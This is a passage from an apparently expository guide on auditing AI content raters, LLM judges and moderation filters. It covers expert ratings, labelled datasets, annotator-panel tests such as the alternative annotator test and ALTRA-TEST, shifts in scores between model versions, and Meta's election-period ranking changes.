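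Natural errors offer a check on results from planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 errors from 83 papers whose authors had acknowledged them. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error. A year later, Jayaram and colleagues selected 29 of the errors, all in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them with a single request, and Google's full review tool, which divides a paper among several agents, found 89.7%. The two studies used different graders and different subsets, so the rise can't be credited entirely to better models.

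With a one-sentence prompt, the same Gemini model had caught only 2% of the mathematical errors Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics and 11% of those in machine learning. With the full instructions, it still caught only 45% and 62%. Natural errors are therefore not always harder to find than planted ones. But somebody had already found the natural errors in the collection, and they were serious enough to need a correction or retraction. Errors that no reader has noticed can't enter such a collection, and they may matter most for an audit.

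Some planted errors are not errors, or leave too little evidence for anyone to find them. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and found that 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors. If the same proportions held throughout and the best system flagged only valid errors, it would have detected about 87% of the valid errors, compared with 71.6% of all planted errors. Errors made by deleting text are especially hard to assess. If a reviewer doesn't mention that a paper lacks a statement about unreported measures, they may have overlooked the omission, or they may have seen many sound papers without such a statement and not consider it a flaw.

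A planted-flaw test also covers only the defects its designer thought of. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the comments that people and AI systems made on 70 real conference papers. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty or scope. An auditor can quickly change a number, but can't easily make an original paper unoriginal without changing anything else. An AI reviewer could therefore catch every planted error and still misjudge which papers are worth publishing.

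## Comparing ratings and filters with expert judgements and labelled data

Planted flaws test a system only on defects that an auditor can create. To test it on ordinary articles and posts, an auditor can compare its outputs with judgements people have already made, such as ratings of news sites, fact-checks, and annotators' labels of posts as hateful or harmless.

The company NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content and whether it corrects its errors. A site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates factual reporting on a 10-point scale, on which higher scores are worse. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* used both ratings so that its results would not depend on one organisation's definition of unreliability. Site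 ratings let an auditor score thousands of links at once, but they are imprecise. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) notes that a NewsGuard score measures the credibility of a source, not the accuracy of a particular article.

Fact-checks are more precise, but each one covers a single claim. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 language models with PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that grades claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". On about 6,100 claims, models without web search or special reasoning abilities scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each grade equal weight. When PolitiFact chose "True", a model that answered "Mostly True" got no more credit than one that answered "Pants on Fire". In earlier work that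 the paper cites, GPT-3 matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts when researchers merged the grades into true and false. On the full scale, it got only 10% of the "True" claims right.

### What overall accuracy hides

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, like the false-alarm rate in a planted-flaw test. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses, or one minus the detection rate. Overall accuracy mixes the two rates in proportions that depend on *h*, the share of harmful items in the test:

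accuracy = 1 − *h* × false negative rate − (1 − *h*) × false positive rate

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services that websites use to detect abusive text. One of its datasets was ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of statements about minority groups, half of them hateful. Google's moderation service and Perspective, a tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, were almost equally accurate on it. The last row below applies their error rates to an invented website where 2% of posts are hateful.

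| | Google | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 39.1% | 1.2% |
| False negative rate | 35.5% | 75.4% |
| Accuracy on ToxiGen | 62.7% | 61.6% |
| Accuracy if 2% of posts are hateful | 61% | 97% |

Google's service flagged more than a third of the harmless statements, while Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ones. On the invented website, a filter that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, so Perspective's seemingly excellent result there doesn't show that it detects hateful statements well.

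### How language models rate news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, compared NewsGuard's ratings with those of six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2, and DeepSeek V3. They collected the homepages of 2,302 English-language news outlets and analysed the 2,286 that every model classified. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of these reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Each model read the text of each homepage and called the outlet reliable or unreliable, without a definition of either word.

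The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable. Agreement varied much more on the outlets it rated reliable. Llama 4 Maverick rated 35% of these unreliable and GPT-4o mini 32%, well above the rates for the other four models.

For 916 of the outlets, Loru and colleagues also had MBFC's credibility ratings. The models often matched more than 90% of the "Low" and "High" ratings, but they differed from one another on the "Medium" outlets. GPT-4o mini classified 75% of these as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini split them more evenly. This suggests that the models use different thresholds for "reliable". The percentages are not error rates, because neither "reliable" nor "unreliable" is the correct label for a "Medium" outlet.

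Among outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models marked down right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that the models learned to treat legitimate right-leaning journalism as suspect because their training data often combined extremist language with misinformation. Alternatively, right-leaning outlets in the reliable group may have had lower NewsGuard scores on average. A strict but politically neutral model would then fail more of them, because it would be more likely to fail an outlet that scores 62 than one that scores 100. Comparing outlets with similar scores would help to separate the two explanations.

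All six models are now well out of date. Other tests had similar results, though none covers the current generation. Yang and Menczer (2024) audited eight models in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* and found that larger ones more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, while smaller ones made more mistakes. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) reports that a later version of that audit covered nine models, whose ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with experts' ratings. An auditor who used one model to check another would therefore have overestimated how well either matched the experts.

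Small samples can also make agreement look more certain than it is. *Brand-as-Memory* reports a correlation of 0.88 between one model's trust in outlets and MBFC's ratings, but with only eight outlets the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00.

### Five moderation services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues used four datasets to send more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse, while ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain more coded hate. One ToxiGen statement, for example, ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without naming a race or using a slur.

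In the first experiment, they compared each service's verdicts with the datasets' labels. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
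| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2%* |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

*These two rates imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

Every service missed a larger share of hate in the two datasets of coded hate than in the two of explicit hate. Every service also wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, a dataset of short posts.

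The results also depended on which group a post was about. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of those it flagged were harmless.

Hartmann and colleagues compared groups using a version of the AUC, which does not require a fixed threshold. It is the probability that a service scores a randomly chosen hateful post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would get 50%. On ToxiGen, the AUC ranged from 71% to 90% across the five services for women and from 49% to 86% for LGBTQ+ people. For disabled people, it was 93% for OpenAI and 41% for Google, which is worse than guessing. Half of each group's test set came from the dataset as a whole, so these figures probably understate the differences between groups.

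The second experiment swapped one identity word for another, such as "gay" for "straight", and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised the hate score on average for every service. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people mostly lowered it. Overall, the swaps affected OpenAI's service the least.

The third experiment used SHAP to identify words that contributed to the errors. SHAP hides different combinations of words and estimates how much each word contributed to the score. Words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" were among the main contributors to false positives. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to misses.

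Two of the researchers then classified a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives from ToxiGen and HateXplain. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives and 6% of Perspective's. Counter-speech, which quotes or answers hate in order to oppose it, made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, made up 10% of OpenAI's. Among the false negatives, 19% to 28% were coded hate, and another 8% to 15% used unfamiliar names for the targeted group. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a service blocks counter-speech. To measure that, an auditor would need to run a separate collection of counter-speech through each service and calculate the share flagged.

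A comparison with labels alone could have missed the reliance on identity words. Among the HateXplain sentences used for the swaps, annotators labelled as hateful 85% of those with identity words and 97% of those with terms for Muslims. A filter that flagged every mention of Muslims would have been right on 97% of the latter. The swaps reveal this reliance because they don't depend on the labels.

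The audit describes the services as they were in 2024. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to repeat that part of the audit.

### When the experts may be wrong

The main objection to this design is that a disagreement between the system and the experts doesn't show which is wrong. Either may have made an error, or they may be applying different standards.

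NewsGuard's critics make the second argument. *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023), published on the conservative site NewsBusters, reports an average advantage of 25 points for liberal outlets. Sibarium (2026) objects in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda above many American news sources. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) reports that NewsGuard is suing the Federal Trade Commission, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* describes appeal judges questioning NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered.

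A 25-point gap could arise without bias if the liberal outlets in the count met NewsGuard's criteria more often. If the critics are right that NewsGuard is too strict with right-leaning outlets, Loru and colleagues' political finding is stronger. Right-leaning outlets that passed an unfairly strict test should be especially reliable, yet the models still marked them down more often. The finding would be weaker if NewsGuard were too lenient towards the right.

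Auditors can check one rater's scores against those of other raters. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 websites and MBFC 3,216, and both had rated 1,691 of the same sites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The table gives four raters' scores for five outlets, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. NewsGuard allows researchers to publish only five of its ratings as examples, which makes audits that rely on it harder to check.

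| Outlet | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With a cut-off of 0.60, NewsGuard and MBFC sort all five outlets the same way, although their scores for Before It's News are far apart. Ad Fontes Media would pass Fox News, and the fact-checkers would fail the *Chicago Tribune*. Raters can disagree much more than this. MBFC gave Common Dreams, a left-leaning site, a score of 0.75, while the fact-checkers gave it 0.03.

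If a model rates the *Chicago Tribune* as unreliable, an auditor with only the fact-checkers' scores would count this as correct, while one with all four sets would see that the other three raters disagree. The raters disagree with one another about Common Dreams, so an auditor couldn't fairly count a rating of unreliable as either right or wrong. The strongest evidence that a model has misjudged an item is that raters with different criteria agree with one another but not with the model. For example, Loru and colleagues could repeat their political comparison using only outlets that both NewsGuard and MBFC rate as reliable. This would make it less likely that one service's mistakes had produced the pattern, but it would not remove a bias that both services share. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their combined ratings would also retain a shared bias.

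A different kind of reference can help with shared bias. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, by Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, compares three models' ratings of 47 outlets with expert assessments and with the opinions of people in different political camps. Unlike a comparison with experts alone, this can show whose views a model's ratings resemble.

Ordinary readers are not necessarily a better reference than experts. Loru and colleagues had 50 volunteers and a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, follow the same steps to assess 27 Italian outlets. The model classed as unreliable every outlet that NewsGuard did, but also 77% of those the volunteers considered reliable. The volunteers' verdicts had little relation to NewsGuard's. The model would look far too harsh if measured against the volunteers, but their judgements may have been poor.

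Differences in standards also affect the moderation results. Hartmann and colleagues define hate speech as a form of discrimination, while Perspective estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. A rude comment that attacks no social group can be toxic without being hateful, so flagging it would be a mistake only by the auditors' standard. Similarly, flagging a reclaimed slur would be correct on a website that bans slurs in every context.

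The labels may also be wrong. When Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the supposed misses, they judged 7% to 12% of them, depending on the service, not to be hateful, and were unsure about another 12% to 18%. For Perspective, they judged 11% not hateful and were unsure about 12%. If these shares also held for ToxiGen alone, removing all the doubtful posts would lower Perspective's false negative rate on that dataset from 75% to about 70%. ToxiGen had more disputed labels than HateXplain, so the correction might need to be larger. But about two thirds of Perspective's misses on ToxiGen would have to be mislabelled to bring the rate down to 50%, so label errors are unlikely to explain most of the misses.

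### Answers the system has already seen

A model may match the experts because it has learned their verdicts. Loru and colleagues repeated their test but gave the models only each outlet's web address. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore do most of the task without reading anything the outlet had published. They may have learned the outlets' reputations from many sources, or learned the ratings themselves. Sibarium reports that NewsGuard began offering its data to AI companies in 2023, so an auditor who uses NewsGuard as a reference may be comparing a model with part of its training material.

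Eldifrawi and colleagues reduced this problem by hiding outlets' names and testing articles published after the models' release. Their test covered 300 outlets with MBFC ratings, including 30 that had appeared only after that release. An older method that relied heavily on models' existing knowledge matched MBFC's factuality ratings for 85% of the outlets, and most of its errors were on the 30 new ones. An audit limited to well-known outlets would have overstated that method's accuracy.

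Moderation datasets have the same weakness. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, also published the Civil Comments dataset. Perspective's AUC was 97% on Civil Comments and between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets. Perspective may have done better on Civil Comments because it was trained on it, but Amazon's service also scored 97% there. The dataset may be easier, or Amazon may have trained on it too, since it is public.

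The prompt can also contain the answer. DeVerna and colleagues improved the models' scores by giving them summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the scores show that the models could find and use a relevant fact-check, not that they could judge a new claim. Models with ordinary web search improved only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online.

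### Thresholds and categories chosen by the auditor

Most moderation services return a score, and whoever uses the service decides how high a score must be to flag a post. Suppose a service gives four hateful posts scores of 0.90, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and four harmless posts scores of 0.30 or less. It ranks every hateful post above every harmless one, so its AUC is 100%. With a threshold of 0.50, it misses three of the four hateful posts and its accuracy is 62.5%. With a threshold of 0.33, it makes no mistakes.

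Something similar may have happened to Perspective on ToxiGen, where its accuracy was 62% but its AUC was 83%. Google's service had about the same accuracy but an AUC of 65%. A lower threshold would probably have improved Perspective's results considerably, while any change of threshold would have helped Google's service much less.

The choice of categories matters too. Google's service scores text for topics such as religion and health, as well as for insults. Hartmann and colleagues list both topics among Google's categories in their appendix. For each dataset, they selected the best-fitting categories and used the highest score among them. If the topic scores were included, a harmless statement about Judaism or disability could have been flagged for its topic alone. They report that Google's false positive rate stayed high in several configurations, which is some evidence against this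 explanation for the false positives, but publishing the results for each category would settle it.

An auditor can choose a threshold on one part of the data and measure errors on the rest, so that the threshold isn't tailored to the test. To compare services, the auditor can set each one's threshold to give the same false positive rate, say 5%, and see how much hate speech each misses. Neither method shows how a particular website moderates its users, because the website chooses its own threshold and may send borderline posts to human moderators. To find that out, an auditor has to test the website itself.

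## Testing a rater against a panel of annotators

Experts rate news sites and check some political claims, but nobody has graded most of the material that an LLM judge scores, so an auditor who wants a reference standard has to recruit people to grade it. A panel of annotators also shows how much people disagree about the task, which a single expert rating can't.

### Building the panel

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend that at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. With only two, the auditor can see which one the machine resembles more, but has no consensus to compare it with. The people should be experts if possible, or at least well-trained crowd workers. If only one expert is available, the auditor can also recruit non-experts and check whether they or the machine come closer to the expert's labels.

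If an auditor asks a panel how good an article is, each person may apply a different standard. A narrower question, such as whether the article names a source for each main claim, leaves less room for this. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven people compared pairs of AI answers on which LLM judges had disagreed. Any two people chose the same overall winner 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 92.8% of the time when comparing the answers on specific qualities. The researchers chose the 21 cases and the two or three qualities to ask about in each, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary material.

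Raw agreement can be misleading. Two people who each call 90% of articles reliable at random will agree on 82% of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 when people always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It also works when some labels are missing or when people rate items on a scale.

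Suppose three invented annotators, Ana, Ben and Chloe, label 100 articles as reliable or unreliable, and an LLM judge labels the same articles:

| Person who disagrees with the other two | LLM matches the majority | LLM doesn't match the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 8 |
| Ana | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 7 | 2 |
| Chloe | 14 | 3 |
| Total | 85 | 15 |

On average, two annotators on the panel disagree on 21.3% of the articles. If 60% of their labels are "reliable", they would disagree by chance on 48% of the articles (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.213 ÷ 0.48, or 0.56.

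### Why human disagreement sets the scale

The LLM agrees with each person on 79% of the articles on average, and the people agree with one another at the same rate. By this measure, the LLM is no more of an outlier than a fourth person might be, so its differences from the majority on 15 of the 100 articles don't necessarily amount to a 15% error rate. If the people had agreed with one another on 98% of the articles, the LLM's 79% would be a serious failure.

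Comparing the LLM with a person by how often each matches the majority is also unfair to the LLM, because the person's own vote counts towards the majority. Ana matches the majority on 94 articles partly because it includes her vote.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and his co-authors solve this problem by leaving out one annotator at a time. They designed their test for researchers who want to replace human annotators with an LLM, but an auditor can use it to check whether a rater differs from human annotators more than they differ from one another.

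The auditor starts by leaving out Ana. For each article, the auditor calculates the share of the remaining people, Ben and Chloe, who gave the same label as the LLM, and the share who gave the same label as Ana. Whichever of the LLM and Ana has the higher share wins the article. With only two possible labels, an article has a winner only when Ben and Chloe agree with each other and the LLM and Ana disagree. The LLM wins the four articles on which Ana alone differed, Ana wins the eight on which the LLM alone differed, and the other 88 are ties.

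A tie counts in favour of both, so the LLM's advantage probability, the share of articles on which it does at least as well as Ana, is 92%. Ana's advantage probability against the LLM is 96%.

The LLM doesn't have to equal Ana, because the test includes a margin, ε, for its lower cost. The auditor scores each article +1 if Ana wins, −1 if the LLM wins and 0 for a tie, and calculates:

t = (mean score − ε) ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √number of articles)

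A sufficiently negative *t* means the LLM is not worse than Ana by more than the margin ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money. An auditor who only wants to know how well a rater works has little reason to favor it for being cheap, so a small margin makes more sense, and the example uses 0.1.

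The auditor then repeats the comparison for Ben and Chloe. Running three tests raises the chance of at least one false win, so the auditor applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each p-value. For three tests at the usual 5% level, the thresholds are 0.0091 for the smallest p-value, 0.0182 for the next and 0.0273 for the largest. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its threshold, and counts that comparison and any with a smaller p-value as wins for the LLM.

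| Person left out | LLM wins | Person wins | Ties | p-value | Threshold | LLM beats this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 14 | 8 | 78 | 0.0005 | 0.0091 | Yes |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | 85 | 0.011 | 0.0182 | Yes |
| Ana | 4 | 8 | 88 | 0.043 | 0.0273 | No |

The LLM beats two of the three people, so it passes the test, which requires it to beat at least half. It passes only because of the margin, since Ben won more articles than the LLM did. With an ε of 0.05, the LLM would beat nobody, so the auditor should choose the margin before seeing any results.

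Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs, all now old, on ten datasets. On images of skin lesions, the models passed when judging colour but struggled to judge shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A model that passes on an average of several qualities can therefore still fail on one of them.

Because ties count for both sides, a useless rater can also pass when nearly all the labels are the same. In one dataset, people gave 89% of news summaries the top score of 5 for factual consistency, so a rater that always answered 5 would pass. To prevent this, the auditor can give more weight to items with rare labels. A weak panel also makes the test easier to pass, which is one reason to report the panel's alpha next to the result.

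### When different people judge different items

Large panels rarely have every annotator label every item. Crowd workers may stop after a few items, and some published datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which has some of the same co-authors, adapts the test to these cases. The adapted version needs at least three human labels for each item, but not a record of who gave them.

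The auditor draws a random sample of the items with replacement and picks three human labels for each. The auditor then makes a second copy of this panel, replaces one label per item with the LLM's, and calculates alpha for both versions:

adjusted gap = alpha with the LLM − alpha without it + 0.1 × (1 − alpha without it)

The last term is the margin, which lets the LLM increase disagreement by up to 10%. The auditor repeats this a few hundred times, and the LLM passes if at least 95% of the adjusted gaps are above zero.

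If the LLM also calls 60% of the articles reliable, adding it to the invented panel would change alpha from 0.556 to about 0.560, well within the margin of 0.044. But the LLM would probably still fail, because with 100 articles the gap varies too much from sample to sample. A rough calculation suggests that it would need about 350 articles to pass. Tasks with only two labels generally need more items than other tasks, for which Omar and colleagues found that about 100 were often enough.

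The researchers tested 18 LLMs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models, on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The results depended more on the task than on the model. Every LLM passed when rating restaurant reviews by stars, but none passed when rating the intensity of loneliness. On that task, the human panel's agreement (alpha) was 0.90, and even the best LLM lowered it to 0.61.

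The new test and the original gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, nine of 11 LLMs passed the new test and none passed the original. An auditor should therefore choose the test in advance too.

The margin grows as the annotators disagree more, so the test stops working when they hardly agree. In simulations, an LLM that gave random labels never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

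### Errors the machine shares with the panel

One of the 20 datasets, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, had known correct answers. People labelled the photographs with 94% accuracy on average. Of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Agreement with a panel is therefore a good guide to accuracy when the panel is usually right.

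The test can't detect errors that the LLM shares with the panel, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. They simulated shared errors by giving each item a tempting wrong label, which annotators chose half the time when they made a mistake. When an LLM made fewer mistakes than the annotators, it passed in every run if it favored the same wrong labels, but in only 91% of runs if it didn't.

Annotators who trust a confident tone would hide the invented news ranker's fault, just as biased fact-checkers would. The same could happen if they favor fluent writing or answers that flatter the reader. Recruiting more annotators with the same bias would only make the auditor more certain of the wrong result.

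An auditor can use an invariance test to check the panel for a bias toward confident writing. Half the panel rates a confident version of each article, and the other half rates a hedged version. If the confident versions get higher reliability scores, the panel isn't a safe reference for reliability. The auditor can also plant errors in the articles, which provides a check that doesn't depend on the panel's opinion.

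### Majority votes and minority views

Calderon and colleagues prove that when people choose among labels, a judge that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score on their test. That is reasonable if the minority is mistaken, but the minority may be right. If two of three annotators call a coded insult harmless and the third, who belongs to the group it targets, recognises it as hateful, a judge gets the best possible score on that post by calling it harmless.

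Omar and colleagues simulated panels in which a larger and a smaller group held different views. An LLM that followed the larger group could pass even when it made somewhat more mistakes than the people did. An LLM that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even when it made fewer mistakes.

Auditors can give more weight to annotators from the affected group, or run the test within each group. Omar and colleagues ran it within groups, using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four LLMs passed the test against the whole panel. When the researchers split the panel into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race, only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed against the 22 Latinx annotators, and one also failed in two other groups.

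This is weak evidence that the three models are misaligned with Latinx annotators in particular. They failed narrowly, and a model that has to pass 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance. Alpha was below the recommended minimum of 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups, but the Latinx group had the highest alpha, 0.25, so its result is easier to interpret than the others.

### How much LLM judges differ from one another

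A panel of language models would be cheaper than a panel of people, but an earlier audit of news ratings found that models agreed with one another much more than with experts. LLM judges also differ enough that one passing a test is little evidence that another would. Cao and colleagues had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers. Two judges chose the same winner 74.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed.

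The judges also compared the answers on 87 specific qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, and agreed 88.2% of the time. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which of two answers about home workouts was better. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful. The judges seem to have seen the same differences but weighed them differently.

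To estimate those weights, Cao and colleagues fitted a model for each judge:

probability of choosing answer A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each *d* records which answer the judge found stronger on one quality, each *w* is the weight of that quality, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. A judge's weights were nearly the same when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the data, but the weights of different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. If a human panel also preferred warm answers to correct ones, that judge could do well on either of the tests above.

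Agreement on specific qualities was high on average, but lower for factual accuracy. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful and 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. Some disagreements are therefore about the facts and not just about priorities.

This method needs only black-box access, so an auditor could use it to estimate how much weight a judge gives to a confident tone compared with sourcing. But the weights describe a statistical pattern, so if confident articles also tend to be clearer, the weight estimated for one quality may include the effect of the other. Only a controlled change to the text would separate the two effects.

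### Why a pass covers only one version

The statistical guarantee behind the AltRA test assumes a fixed model and a fixed prompt, but developers replace their models every few months. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (October 2026), Zhang and Yang measured what happens to a judge's scores when only the version changes. They had an older and a newer version of each of three open-weight models score 348 machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt.

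They also ran each version twice to measure random variation. The third column below shows how much of the top 30% of proposals changed between versions, and the last column shows that change minus the change between two runs of the same version.

| Version change | Average score | Change in the top 30% | Excess over the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
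| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter* | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

*SD = standard deviations. \*The 95% confidence interval includes zero.*

Gemma's average hardly changed, but the new version picked many proposals that the old one hadn't. It was stricter than the old version on proposals that human reviewers had rated poorly and more lenient on those they had rated highly. The new versions of Gemma and Qwen were also both much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. A new version can be an improvement, but auditors can't tell whether it is by testing the old one.

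The new Mistral model was clearly worse. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem didn't appear when the model reviewed code. So a pass may not carry over to a new prompt or kind of material either.

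Zhang and Yang propose checking each new version on a fixed set of items, which takes about 200 calls to the model. The auditor first checks whether the scores have bunched together. If they have, Zhang and Yang advise against using the new version. If the order has changed by more than the noise floor, they advise rescoring everything. Finally, if only the general level has moved, they advise adjusting the scale. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the thresholds need testing on other models.

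A small sample can also understate how much a rater has changed between versions. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 on 48 proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, and the two models disagreed about whether to accept 12.5% of them. On the larger pool, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter, and the models disagreed on 33% of the proposals.

An auditor who has collected labels from a human panel can reuse them to run the full test on each new version of the rater. But the labels should stay private so that later versions can't learn them in training.

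## Audits of providers that may answer auditors differently

Every outside audit relies on the assumption that the auditor sees what users see. If a provider recognised an auditor's queries and answered them differently, even a careful audit would describe a different system from the one people use. The assumption can also fail without deception, because a company may change its ranking during a study or supply faulty data.

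### What happened in Meta's research collaborations

The 2020 election experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds was part of a collaboration between Meta and academics. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. The Facebook experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Writing for Meta in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023) presented the collaboration's results as further evidence that the company's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation.

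During the experiment, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate Facebook data to estimate the effect of these changes. From election day until early March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than before. If that fall applied to the whole experiment and only to the ranked feed, Facebook's usual ranking would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, not 40.9% less. This estimate is rough because the changes covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

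Some of the changes directly affected how Facebook judged quality. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo. Facebook scored news publishers for quality and showed posts from low scorers to fewer people. It ended many of these measures after the election and briefly brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In terms of the invented news ranker, Facebook raised *a*, the weight on reliability, while outsiders were measuring it.

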